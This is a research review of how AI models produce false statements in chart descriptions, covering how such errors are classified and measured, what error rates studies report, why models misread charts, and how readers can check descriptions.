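# False statements in AI-written chart descriptions: how they arise, how they are detected, and whether interactive checking helps readers

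## What counts as a false statement in a chart description?

A chart description puts into words what a chart shows. It may be a caption, a summary in an article, or alt text, which screen-reading software speaks aloud to people who cannot see the image. Early programs wrote descriptions by filling in templates. Language models now write them freely, and some of what they write does not match the chart. Researchers call generated content a hallucination when its source contradicts it or does not support it. They use "faithfulness" to mean how well a description matches its chart. To apply either term, they have to decide what to compare the text with and how much of it to judge at once.

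### Two routes from chart to text

A model can describe a chart from its image or from its underlying data. If it is given the image, it receives a grid of pixels and has to work out which label belongs to which bar, point or line segment (the chart's marks) and where each mark stands against the axis. Models that accept images as well as text are called multimodal. If it is given the data, it receives the table of values behind the chart, often with the chart's specification, a structured record of the chart type, the title and which column goes on which axis. Hoque and Islam (2024) surveyed both kinds of system in *Natural Language Generation for Visualizations* and considered working from images harder, because the model must first interpret the picture.

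Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChartFI* that a table carries no colour or layout, so a model that receives only the table has no basis for calling the falling line red. Some systems therefore add a scene graph, a tree that lists every visual element with its coordinates and colour. Software can extract this graph accurately when the chart is an SVG file, a web format that stores shapes instead of pixels. Other systems convert the chart image into a table and write the description from that. Wang and colleagues warn that when programs use such a conversion to check descriptions, errors in the extraction carry over into everything that depends on it.

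The route affects both how difficult the task is and what evidence is available later to check whether a sentence is true.

### Why each statement needs its own verdict

Take an invented case. A line chart shows yearly visits to a public library, in thousands: 120 in 2019, 60 in 2020, 75 in 2021, 90 in 2022, 110 in 2023 and 105 in 2024. A model generates this description:

> Library visits halved in 2020. They then rose every year to 2024. They peaked in 2023. They ended 12.5% below their 2019 level. Longer opening hours drove the recovery.

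Two of these sentences are right, two are wrong, and the last can't be checked against the chart. Labelling the whole paragraph "inaccurate" would be correct, but an editor would still not know what to cut.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* when they built CHOCOLATE, a dataset of machine-written chart captions in which human annotators labelled the errors. They counted a caption as factual only if every sentence in it was factual. The library description fails that test, but so would a description with five wrong sentences, so the team computed error rates per sentence. This also makes comparisons between models fairer, because some models write longer captions, which have more room for errors.

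A sentence can still be too large a unit to judge, because it can combine a true claim with a false one. In "Visits halved in 2020 and then rose every year to 2024", the first claim is true and the second is false. The natural unit is the statement, the smallest part of a description that can be true or false by itself, so Wang and colleagues split each description into single insights before judging them. But they object to metrics from photo captioning that split a text into separate words and phrases, because the parts of a chart description depend on one another. For example, "They then rose" can't be judged true or false until the reader knows what "they" refers to and when "then" begins.

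*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) studied data-to-text generation, the task of producing prose from structured data such as a table. Its annotators highlighted individual wrong words. When two people marked the same 100 outputs, they agreed only weakly on which words were wrong, but they agreed better on how many errors an output contained.

### Four levels of content, and what could settle each

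How to check a statement depends on the kind of content it contains. The most widely used classification for charts comes from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* by Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021). They asked 120 people to describe charts from a set of 50 and sorted the resulting 2,147 sentences into four levels.

Level 1 statements describe how the chart is constructed, meaning its type, title, axes, axis ranges and colours. They can be checked against either the specification or the picture, so there is little to dispute, but mistakes can still be serious. A description of the library chart that omits the words "in thousands" turns 105,000 visits into 105.

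Level 2 covers statistics and relations, such as averages, extremes, correlations and comparisons between points. A checker can verify these by calculating them from the underlying data. Lundgard and Satyanarayan call the content of Levels 1 and 2 perceiver-independent, meaning that a program can generate it without any person or machine looking at the rendered chart. The evidence is weaker when a checker has only the image. For example, if the library chart prints no values beside its points, a reader who takes the 2024 point for 104 will calculate a shortfall of 13.3% against 2019, and one who takes it for 106 will get 11.7%. Judging whether "12.5%" is false then requires some tolerance for misreading.

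Level 3 covers trends and patterns as a viewer perceives them. One sentence in the corpus describes technology share prices that "seem to fluctuate but nevertheless increase over time", and no standard formula decides whether prices seem to fluctuate. Lundgard and Satyanarayan call such content perceiver-dependent and say it requires the rendered chart and some common knowledge. The evidence for or against such a statement is how competent viewers read the chart, and viewers differ. One participant wrote that the COVID-19 death rate rises "exponentially" with age. In the mathematical sense, each equal step in age would have to multiply the rate by the same factor, which can be tested against the data. In everyday speech the word means "fast", and the sentence may be accurate in that sense. Other trend sentences need only arithmetic to check, such as "They then rose every year to 2024", which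 amounts to four comparisons between neighbouring years.

At level 4, a description brings in context from outside the chart. The same share-price description attributes the 2008 drop to the financial crisis. This explanation is reasonable, but a chart of share prices can't establish it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a news report or an expert. Wang and colleagues took their charts from research papers and used the paragraphs in each paper that discuss the chart as evidence.

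Levels 3 and 4 together made up 55.8% of the sentences in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's corpus. The researchers supplied the level 1 sentences and asked participants to go beyond them, so the figure reflects that prompting. Even so, a checker that has only a table of values will probably encounter many sentences that it can't check, or can check only after someone decides what a word like "sharp" means.

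### Contradicted, unsupported, misleading

Let D stand for everything that the chart and its data establish, and s for a statement. There are three possibilities:

- D ⊨ s: the statement follows from the data, so the data support it.
- D ⊨ ¬s: the negation of the statement follows from the data, so the data contradict it.
- Neither s nor ¬s follows from D, and the statement is unsupported.

Contradictions of the source and additions that cannot be verified from it have older names in research on text generation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination, and gives the example of a sports report that put a team's record at 18-4 when the input listed five losses. It calls an unverifiable addition an extrinsic hallucination. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) uses both terms for text about charts.

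The logical notation comes from *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024), which argues that the usual definitions group different failures together. In its example, the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant. The output "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" keeps everything in the input and adds a detail, while "a veggie restaurant" adds the same detail but leaves out that the restaurant is cheap and Italian. The intrinsic/extrinsic scheme classifies both as extrinsic. Van Deemter proposes checking both whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output, so that omissions are also detected.

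For chart descriptions, most of this difficulty goes away when each statement is judged separately. "Affordable", "Italian" and "veggie" become three statements. The input supports two of them and doesn't settle the third. Whether the description covers everything in the input also matters less. Van Deemter notes that a summary or caption should follow from its source but need not reproduce all of it.

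An unsupported statement may still be true. The library may well have extended its hours, and the longer hours may well have brought people back. Researchers differ on whether a description should include such a sentence. Huang and colleagues count any content that is absent from the chart as a factual error. Wang and colleagues want every claim to be faithful to the data, but they also say that a good description uses domain knowledge to explain causes and implications. Both demands are sensible, but one sentence can meet the second while failing the first. The practical answer is to label such statements "unsupported", so that readers know to look for evidence elsewhere, and to reserve "false" for statements that the chart or its data contradict.

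Misleading statements are harder to classify because they can follow logically from the data. "Visits rose by 75% between 2020 and 2024" follows from the library data (60 to 105), but a reader who sees only that sentence will picture a thriving library and will not suspect that visits in 2020 were half those of the year before. Van Deemter discusses such cases as half-truths, where a true output leads the hearer to infer something false. His example is a man who boasts of a permanent job without mentioning that his employer is nearly bankrupt. Calling a statement misleading means predicting what a reader will conclude from it, and the data alone cannot confirm that prediction. Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree substantially when they apply categories of this kind.

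### Two ways of sorting errors

The CHOCOLATE typology sorts factual errors by the part of the content that is wrong. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a chart of voter turnout by ethnic group in US midterm elections from 1986 to 2014. The library sentences in the last column are invented to match.

| Type | What is wrong | Error about the turnout chart | Error about the library chart |
|---|---|---|---|
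| Value | A number | Turnout among Asians was 20.4% in 1990 | Visits fell to 65,000 in 2020 |
| Label | A name, category or other text element | Asians have the highest turnout | The vertical axis counts book loans |
| Trend | The direction of a change or comparison | Turnout is increasing overall | Visits rose from 2023 to 2024 |
| Magnitude | The size of a change whose direction is right | Turnout is decreasing sharply | Visits plunged in 2024 |
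| Out-of-context | The content does not occur in the chart | Vietnamese voters have the highest turnout among Asians | Longer opening hours drove the recovery |

The typology also includes nonsense (broken or disconnected strings of words) and grammatical errors, though Huang and colleagues do not treat grammatical errors as factual ones.

The boundaries between some error types, and between errors and acceptable wording, are unclear. A magnitude error depends on an adjective or a verb, but the definition does not set the percentage at which a fall becomes a plunge. Library visits fell by 4.5% in 2024, which most people would not call a plunge. Wrong years are also hard to classify. They are value errors by definition, because value errors include numbers on an axis and label errors concern text that is not a number. But a sentence that assigns the maximum to the wrong year makes the same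 kind of mistake as one that assigns the highest turnout to the wrong group, which Huang and colleagues classify as a label error.

The annotators found it easier, though not trivial, to judge whether a sentence agrees with its chart at all. Across 5,323 sentences, majority-vote agreement was 91%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.63. These judgments are reliable enough to tally, but a few in any collection will be debatable.

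*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* uses fewer categories and sorts errors by how the text relates to the data. Its example is a phone whose record lists the colours black, blue and grey and a display of 320 by 240 pixels. A text that gives the display as 320 by 320 is *incorrect* because it contradicts the record. A statement that the phone is produced in Finland is *not checkable*. A statement that it is available in black is *misleading* because the record lists two more colours. A remark that the data seem incomplete falls under *other*, a category for text that is irrelevant, repetitive or badly written. The scheme does not separate wrong names from wrong numbers, to keep the boundaries between categories clear and help annotators agree. It is meant for text about structured data in general, but one of the paper's five tasks was to caption a time series from its table of values, so the scheme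 already covers chart captions written from the underlying data.

The two schemes partly overlap. CHOCOLATE's value, label, trend and magnitude errors are all types of *incorrect* statement, and its out-of-context errors roughly correspond to *not checkable* statements. It has no category for *misleading* statements, so an annotator following its definitions would accept the sentence about the 75% rise. CHOCOLATE's finer categories are more useful for finding out what a model does badly, such as reading values or judging slopes. The coarser scheme is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a sentence, because it separates contradicted statements, which need correction, from uncheckable ones, which need a source.

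### The library description, statement by statement

| Statement | Level | Verdict | CHOCOLATE type | Data-to-text category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits halved in 2020 | 2, statistics | Supported | – | – |
| They then rose every year to 2024 | 3, trend (reducible to level 2) | Contradicted | Trend | Incorrect |
| They peaked in 2023 | 2, statistics | Contradicted | Value or label | Incorrect |
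| They ended 12.5% below their 2019 level | 2, statistics | Supported | – | – |
| Longer opening hours drove the recovery | 4, outside context | Unsupported | Out-of-context | Not checkable |

In the sentence "Visits halved in 2020," the verb implies a comparison with 2019. Visits fell from 120 in 2019 to 60 in 2020, so the statement is true.

The statement *They then rose every year to 2024* is false because "every year" allows no exceptions and visits fell from 110 in 2023 to 105 in 2024. "Then" means starting from 2020, and visits did rise in each of the next three years, from 60 to 75, 90 and then 110. The statement would be true if it ended with "2023" instead of "2024".

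"They peaked in 2023" is false because an unqualified peak is the highest value in the series, which is the 120 of 2019. The 110 of 2023 is only a local high, above the values for 2022 and 2024. The sentence could be read as continuing the previous one and meaning "peaked after the 2020 low", which would be correct. Van Deemter is right that a judge should interpret each sentence in its context, but the description covers the whole period and its next sentence returns to 2019, so the plain reading is better. The sentence also contradicts the claim that visits rose every year to 2024, since they could not then have peaked in 2023. A careful reader could tell from the text alone that at least one of the two statements was false, but would need the data to see that both are.

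*They ended 12.5% below their 2019 level.* This is the most precise claim in the description, and it is true. The first value is 120 and the last is 105, a drop of 15, which is 12.5% of 120.

The sentence *Longer opening hours drove the recovery* presupposes a recovery, which the data partly support, since visits climbed from 60 back to 105. It also asserts that longer opening hours caused the recovery. The chart neither confirms nor refutes this, because it has no information about opening hours, and even a second line showing them would establish only that hours and visits moved together.

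The description's overall faithfulness score depends on whether unsupported statements count as errors. If they do, as they do for Huang and colleagues, two of the five statements are free of error and the score is 40%. If only contradictions count, three are free of error and the score is 60%. Error rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat unsupported statements the same way.

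### When the chart itself misleads

All of these verdicts depend on whether a statement matches the chart or its data, not on whether it is true of the world. Van Deemter notes the same limit in his own analysis, which covers only whether the output matches the input. If the library's door counter was broken for half of 2020, the statement that visits halved is faithful to the chart but may still be wrong.

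Charts can mislead even when every value in them is accurate, and Hoque and Islam note that charts made by people can spread misinformation. Suppose the library publishes its chart from 2020 onwards and leaves out 2019. "Visits peaked in 2023" now matches every mark on the chart, and a checker with access to that chart alone would have to pass it. Or suppose the chart keeps all six years but its vertical axis starts at 50 instead of zero. The 2020 point then sits at one seventh of the height of the 2019 point, and a model that works from the image might write that visits all but vanished. That describes how the line looks, but it is false because the library still had 60,000 visits. A checker therefore has to choose whether to judge the sentence by the picture or by the table. For claims about quantities, it should use the underlying data wherever they are available, since readers take such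 claims to be about the library, not the drawing.

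## How often do models get charts and tables wrong?

Measured error rates for machine-written descriptions range from about one statement in twenty to more than half of all sentences. The lowest rates come from recent models, but the studies also counted different things, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the study's design.

### Text written from tables

Researchers were counting errors in data-to-text generation before large language models took over the task. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) examined 21 basketball reports that three neural systems had written from game statistics. Three crowd workers marked the errors in every report, and the majority view decided most disagreements. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report. The reports averaged 289 words, so there was roughly one error every 15 words.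 Of the errors, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names. Thomson and Reiter checked each report against the real game, so they did not count an invented detail as an error if it turned out to be true.

By 2024, general-purpose language models could write such texts from an instruction alone. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* tested four of them on 500 inputs from five tasks, and 100 crowd workers marked the errors in the 2,000 outputs. At least one error appeared in 85.6% of the texts from Llama 2, 81.2% of those from Mistral and 75.6% of those from Zephyr, all open models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was 60.6%. GPT-3.5 also had the fewest errors per text, with an average of 1.39, while Mistral had the most, with 3.85. The task mattered at least as much as the model. Weather forecasts, which condense five days of readings into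 a paragraph, averaged more than eight errors each.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, reran the test on newer models, using GPT-5.1 to find and count errors. One task was to write chart captions from a table of health data over time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 0.53 errors per caption, while Alibaba's open Qwen3 models made 0.99 at 32 billion parameters and 2.11 at 1.7 billion.

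GPT-4.1 made an average of 0.57 errors per text across the five tasks. The 2024 figure for GPT-3.5 was 1.39 when people counted the errors and 2.42 when GPT-4 did. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the judge changed along with the models, but 0.57 is less than half the lower GPT-3.5 figure.

### Descriptions of charts

Early error rates were higher for charts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues labelled the CHOCOLATE captions and found factual errors in 974 of 1,187 captions (82%) and 2,762 of 5,323 sentences (52%). The captions came from systems ranging from small models trained specifically on charts to GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 multimodal model.

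A later test, *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave four models the data table and specification for each of 20 line charts of data over time, so the models didn't have to read an image. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 80 summaries with 1,083 sentences in total, and the team identified 199 problems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

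| Problem | Share | Count | False statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend direction: a rise described as a fall, or the reverse | 22.1% | 44 | Yes |
| Detail omission: the summary skips a turning point or a whole line | 22.1% | 44 | No |
| Extremum: a local high or low presented as the overall one | 12.6% | 25 | Yes |
| Junk description: vague generalities or pointless values | 12.1% | 24 | No |
| Multidimensional trend: several lines confused or wrongly compared | 10.0% | 20 | Yes |
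| Proportion perception: "significant" used of a minor change | 9.1% | 18 | Yes |
| Range: wrong start or end of a trend | 4.0% | 8 | Yes |
| Cyclicality: a repeating pattern where there is none | 3.5% | 7 | Yes |
| Numerical value: a misstated or miscalculated number | 3.0% | 6 | Yes |
| Stability: fluctuating data described as stable, or the reverse | 1.5% | 3 | Yes |

The total of 199 overstates the number of false statements because it includes omissions and junk descriptions. A summary of the library chart that reports the recovery after 2020 but omits the dip in 2024 can still contain only true sentences. Most junk descriptions, such as a remark that some countries grow faster than others, can also be true. Without these two categories, 131 problems remain, and the rate falls from 18 to 12 per 100 sentences.

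Wrong numbers made up only 3% of the errors. Wang and colleagues explain that the summaries rarely contained anything that required a calculation, so the models' poor arithmetic caused few errors. In basketball reports, which are full of statistics, wrong numbers made up 44% of the errors.

### ChartFI-Bench

*ChartFI* includes the newest models in these studies. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *ChartInsighter*, built its dataset, ChartFI-Bench, which has 896 charts and a reference description for each.

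They started with 302,977 figures from 54,335 papers that were posted as preprints between January 2024 and February 2026 and accepted by leading conferences or journals. A multimodal model picked out the data charts and discarded those with too little to describe. Three of the researchers then removed unclear, overly simple and near-duplicate charts by hand, which left 1,530. The team kept only charts that the surrounding paper discussed in enough detail to support at least three findings. The final set leans heavily towards computer science, which supplied 714 of the 896 charts. It also leans towards figures that combine several plots (608 charts), and heatmaps are the most common type.

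GPT-5.2 drafted each reference description from the chart image, and Gemini 3.0 Pro revised the draft using the paper's paragraphs about the chart. Three researchers then checked every claim against the chart and the paper. They corrected misread values and wrongly identified extremes, and deleted claims they could not verify. The dataset includes 896 of the 992 descriptions. The checking and the manual selection of charts together took about 182 person-hours.

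The references serve to measure how much of a chart's important content a description covers, and they don't affect the faithfulness scores. For faithfulness, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the description directly with the chart image and flags errors. The score is the share of statements without an error.

Each of the seven models under test received the same instruction, to describe the chart in a paragraph of at least 150 words.

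| Model | Access | Faithfulness | Wrong statements per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 0.950 | 5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Proprietary | 0.947 | 5.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Proprietary | 0.871 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | Proprietary | 0.864 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 0.859 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Open | 0.813 | 18.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Open | 0.735 | 26.5 |

The difference between the top two models is too small to support a ranking, particularly as one Gemini model was grading another. Language models tend to favour their own output, so *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* excluded GPT-4 from the comparison it was judging. The gap between the top two and the rest is much harder to dismiss. In a sample of 80 descriptions, the automatic faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with expert ratings, which supports the judge's ranking of descriptions more than the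 exact percentages. The scores apply only to models available in early 2026.

### Why these figures do not form a trend line

Models have almost certainly become better at describing charts, but we can't tell by how much from the reported figures. In date order, these are errors in 52% of sentences in 2023, 12 false statements per 100 sentences in the *ChartInsighter* test, and 5 wrong statements per 100 for the best model in 2026.

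For one thing, the charts became harder. ChartFI-Bench deliberately excludes simple charts, so GPT-5.4 would probably score higher on the charts that researchers used in 2023. The choice of charts can change the rate a lot even within a single paper. After its test on 20 charts, *ChartInsighter* introduced a larger dataset of 75 charts, and six recruited annotators labelled the summaries using the same list of problems. GPT-4 had 0.48 problems per sentence, compared with an average of 0.18 for the four models in the first test. GPT-4 may have been the weakest of the four, which would explain some of the difference, but the charts and annotators had also changed.

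The error rate also depends on what is counted. If every sentence contains three independent statements and 95% of statements are correct, the chance that a whole sentence is correct is 0.95³, or about 86%. For the same text, a study that counts statements could therefore report an error rate of 5%, and one that counts sentences could report 14%. Easy statements also lower the error rate. In the first *ChartInsighter* test, the models made no errors when they described a chart's title, labels and axes. A description with ten analytical statements, one of them wrong, scores 90%. If the model adds ten correct statements about axes and colours, the score rises to 95%, although the analysis is no better. This is a practical concern for ChartFI-Bench, because Wang and colleagues observed a strong preference for this kind of content.

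Judges differ even when they read the same text. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, crowd workers found an error in 60.6% of GPT-3.5's outputs, while GPT-4 found one in 75.8%. Across all outputs, the people and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as wrong, but they agreed on only 6.3%. There is no simple correction for this, because language models are sometimes stricter than people and sometimes more lenient. In a 2024 competition for English and Spanish data-to-text systems, analysed by Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), language models and people usually ranked the systems alike, but the language models tended to give higher scores.

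Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Llama-4-Scout made about five times as many errors per statement as GPT-5.4 when the same judge checked both models on the same charts. A reader choosing between models can trust that ratio more than either error rate.

### From single statements to whole descriptions

People usually read a whole description, and even a low error rate per statement can leave most descriptions with an error. If each statement is independently correct with probability *p*, all *n* are correct with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 statements that are each 95% likely to be correct, that probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two out of three such descriptions would contain at least one error.

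| Correct per statement | All correct, 5 statements | All correct, 10 statements | All correct, 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.5% (Llama-4-Scout) | 21% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 87.1% (Claude-Sonnet-4.6) | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 95% (GPT-5.4) | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For 90% of 20-statement descriptions to be free of error, the rate per statement would have to reach about 99.5%.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for 20 statements about each of 100 invented tables. The statements made claims about groups of rows, such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Human annotators checked the statements for 30 tables per model. They judged 96.5% of the statements from the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, to be correct, and 56.3% of those from the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. If the errors were independent, about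 49% of the best model's sets of 20 would be entirely correct, compared with about one in 100,000 of the weakest model's. The tables had only 15 rows, and the output was a list of separate claims, so a connected description of a complex chart may well be harder to get right.

One misreading can make several statements in a chart description false, so the convenient assumption that errors are independent is usually a poor one. Suppose a model looks at the library chart and reads the 2019 value as 100 thousand visits when it is really 120 thousand. It might then write that visits fell by 40% in 2020, that they peaked in 2023, and that they ended 5% above their 2019 level. All three statements are false because of that one misread point. Swapping two colours in a legend can cause even more errors, because everything the model writes about either line may then be wrong.

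Clustering of this kind concentrates errors in fewer descriptions without changing the average number. At 95% accuracy per statement, a 20-statement description contains one error on average. If every description had exactly one error, none would be error-free. If the errors were as concentrated as possible, one description in 20 would be entirely wrong and the other 95% would be error-free. The 36% figure lies between these extremes of 0% and 95%, so accuracy per statement does not by itself determine how many descriptions are error-free.

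A more realistic case has easy and hard charts. Say that 80% of charts are easy and the model gets 99% of its statements about them right, while for the other 20% it manages only 79%. The overall rate is still 95%, but the share of 20-statement descriptions without any error rises to

0.8 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79²⁰ ≈ 66%.

The faulty descriptions are correspondingly worse. They contain an average of 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.6 if errors were independent.

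The published counts show that errors cluster in some texts. The CHOCOLATE captions averaged 4.5 sentences, and 48% of the sentences were correct. If errors were independent, fewer than 4% of captions of that length would have been entirely correct, but 18% were (213 of 1,187). Part of this gap comes from pooling good systems with bad ones and short captions with long ones. But the pattern also holds for a single model. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.39 errors per text in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*. If those errors had been spread randomly, about 25% of the texts would have had none (e^−1.39, from the Poisson distribution for randomly scattered events). Crowd workers found no errors in 39%. The mix of easy and hard tasks probably explains much of this difference.

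Clustering also changes what a reader can learn from checking a single statement. In the example with easy and hard charts, each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a reader finds one error, the chart is probably a hard one, and the chance for each remaining statement rises to about 18%. If the reader instead finds that the statement is correct, the chance for the others falls only slightly, to about 4%.

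## Why do models misdescribe charts, and can better generation prevent it?

A model may misdescribe a chart because it misreads the picture, miscalculates from values it has read correctly, or attaches a true value to the wrong claim. It may also add facts or guesses from outside the chart, or answer a question that can't be settled from the chart. These causes need different remedies. Giving the model the underlying data, for example, means it no longer has to read values off an axis, but it can still invent an explanation for them.

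### Misreading marks and axes

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only whether a chart's values were printed on it. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts both ways and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recover the numbers. When the model filled in a whole table, its values were off by an average of 1.3% with printed numbers and 7.2% without them. Asking for one value at a time made little difference (1.8% and 7.4%). The model is bad at measuring a position against an axis. It can read a chart's layout, since in a separate test it produced a table with the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts.

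A 7% error in reading a chart can reverse some statements. The library had 110,000 visits in 2023 and 105,000 in 2024. A model that reads the 2024 point 7% too high gets about 112,000 and will report that visits rose when they fell.

He and colleagues then tested a range of models on 3,600 charts without printed values and found many recurring errors. On line charts, models smoothed over sudden spikes or repeated a neighbouring value. A bar of zero height often led to errors in the values after it, and on axes with large numbers the models miscounted digits. Values late in a table were less accurate than early ones. He and colleagues suggest that models estimate each value partly from those they have already written, so one mistake could lead to another.

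Models also often infer a trend from the title, legend and labels instead of from the slope of the line, according to the survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026). For example, a model might write "rose every year" because a chart is titled "Library visits recover", without checking the line.

Newer models still misread difficult charts. For *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without tools in July 2026 on 100 questions about professional charts, such as survival curves and wind maps. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, answered 45.0% correctly, although leading models score 80–90% on several older chart tests. The score is low partly because the team kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed. Models often picked the right curve but misjudged its height. In a diagram that showed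 flows as bands of different widths, every model found the widest flow into one sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it.

More reasoning helps somewhat. Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at two reasoning settings. Eleven did better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. In the reasoning the researchers reviewed, models often misread a value and reasoned from it without rechecking the chart.

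Training aimed at the weakness helps more. He et al. first taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to locate single points in a coordinate system, and then to turn whole charts into tables. Its average error fell from 16.0% to 4.9% of the largest value in the chart, lower than any larger model's in the test. On the library chart, an error of that size is about 6,000 visits, still more than the 5,000-visit difference between 2023 and 2024.

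### Faulty calculation and comparison

Some errors occur after the model has read the chart correctly. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL a standard chart-reading test and asked them to explain each choice. The test used newly generated data so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Of 1,060 answers, 309 were wrong, and the team sorted these by the error in the explanation. Many involved a misread value, a misread colour or attention to the wrong mark. In others the model had the right values but drew the wrong conclusion, for instance reading A as 79 and B as 60 and then calling A the smaller. The sorting is approximate, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

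Models also make calculation errors when a description contains many statistics. In *ChartInsighter*, Wang and colleagues found that summaries from VL2NL, an earlier system that uses a language model to describe charts from their specifications, frequently got maxima, minima and medians wrong. Calculation is the easiest cause of error to remove, because a short program given the right table will find the right maximum every time.

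### Local highs and confused lines

Models also make mistakes about peaks when they are given only the data table, without a picture of the chart. GPT-4 wrote that Google's share price peaked in 2008, but it peaked in 2007. In another summary from the *ChartInsighter* tests, a model wrote that Google's price "rose before 2010 and peaked in 2012", but the 2012 peak belonged to a different line.

A long series has many highs, each the highest point of some period, and a claim about one of them becomes false when the model leaves out the period. Mixing up lines is similar because the value is real but the model attaches it to the wrong subject. Models that work from an image can also make this mistake by reading the legend correctly but matching a colour to the wrong line, an error that *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* calls legend-series confusion.

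### Context from outside the chart

Explanations such as "longer opening hours drove the recovery" come from outside the chart. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout describe 102 charts under four conditions, producing 1,224 descriptions. The models had to label each claim as direct, derived or speculative, with speculative meaning that it relied on information outside the input. They labeled 73.9% of their claims about real-world significance speculative, which shows that models can often flag such claims when told to. The figure doesn't measure how often models add context unasked, because the prompt had asked for a section on significance.

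The models were worse at rating how complete their evidence was. In one condition, the prompt stated that supporting material, such as a data table, existed but had been withheld. All three models still had only the image, yet they rated their evidence as more complete than when the prompt didn't mention the material. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 1.83 to 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Training data may encourage models to add context. *CHARTCAP* (Lim, Ahn and Kim, 2025) points out that datasets of real charts usually take their captions from the documents in which the charts appeared, where the caption writers could rely on the surrounding text. In one example, the caption comments on missing error bars and names parameters that the image does not show. A model trained on such pairs learns to guess, because it has to produce words that its input does not support. If a library's annual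 report had captioned the visits chart "Longer opening hours bring readers back", a model trained on that caption would learn to give a reason when a line recovers.

Lim and colleagues therefore built a dataset, ChartCap, whose captions draw only on the image. They started with 3.1 million images from four existing collections and proceeded in four stages:

1. An open model removed everything that was not a single data chart, which left 1.2 million images.
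2. GPT-4o identified each chart's type and title. The team kept nine common types, about 577,000 charts.
3. Two models extracted the facts that a caption for that type of chart should contain. GPT-4o handled overall trends and comparisons, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled exact values, because in a trial on 100 charts GPT-4o had an accuracy of only 68% on such tasks and Claude 94%. If the chart lacked an item, the models wrote "not specified".
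4. GPT-4o mini turned these notes into prose.

The result was 565,000 captions averaging 231 words. People checked only the test set. For each test caption, Claude redrew the chart from the caption and a person compared the two pictures, which took about 6 seconds, compared with 145 for checking a caption directly. Of the 68,000 captions checked this way, 56,000 passed. The 509,000 training captions did not go through this check. In a sample of 100, the extraction stage was 94% accurate. The training captions leave out the surrounding document but still contain misreadings.

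The team then trained Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, on these captions. Its score on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference caption, rose from 8.4 to 23.8. When the model was trained on 250,000 of the original document captions instead, its score fell to 0.09. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference captions came from the same pipeline as the first set of training captions. Document captions are also far shorter, so a model that had learned to write brief, true captions would score badly too.

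The human comparisons are better evidence. Crowd workers judged that the ChartCap-trained model hallucinated less than both the same model without that training and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On charts from another dataset, they preferred its captions to human-written ones. But the workers only compared captions, so the results don't show how many statements were still false.

### Answering when the chart has no answer

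A model may also fail to notice that a chart lacks the information needed to answer a question. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. The questions fall into 12 categories, which combine three types of question with four relations between question and chart. Descriptive questions ask for something that can be read off the chart, reasoning questions need a calculation or inference, and open-ended questions ask for analysis or prediction. The table illustrates the four relations with invented questions about the library chart and gives the percentage of responses without hallucination for four of the models tested.

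| Relation to the chart | Library example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: a different topic | How many buses ran on Sundays? | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 65.1 |
| Inexistent: related, but missing | How many people visited in 2018? | 52.6 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 69.8 |
| Contradictory: a false premise | Visits rose in 2024. By how much? | 49.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 19.1 |
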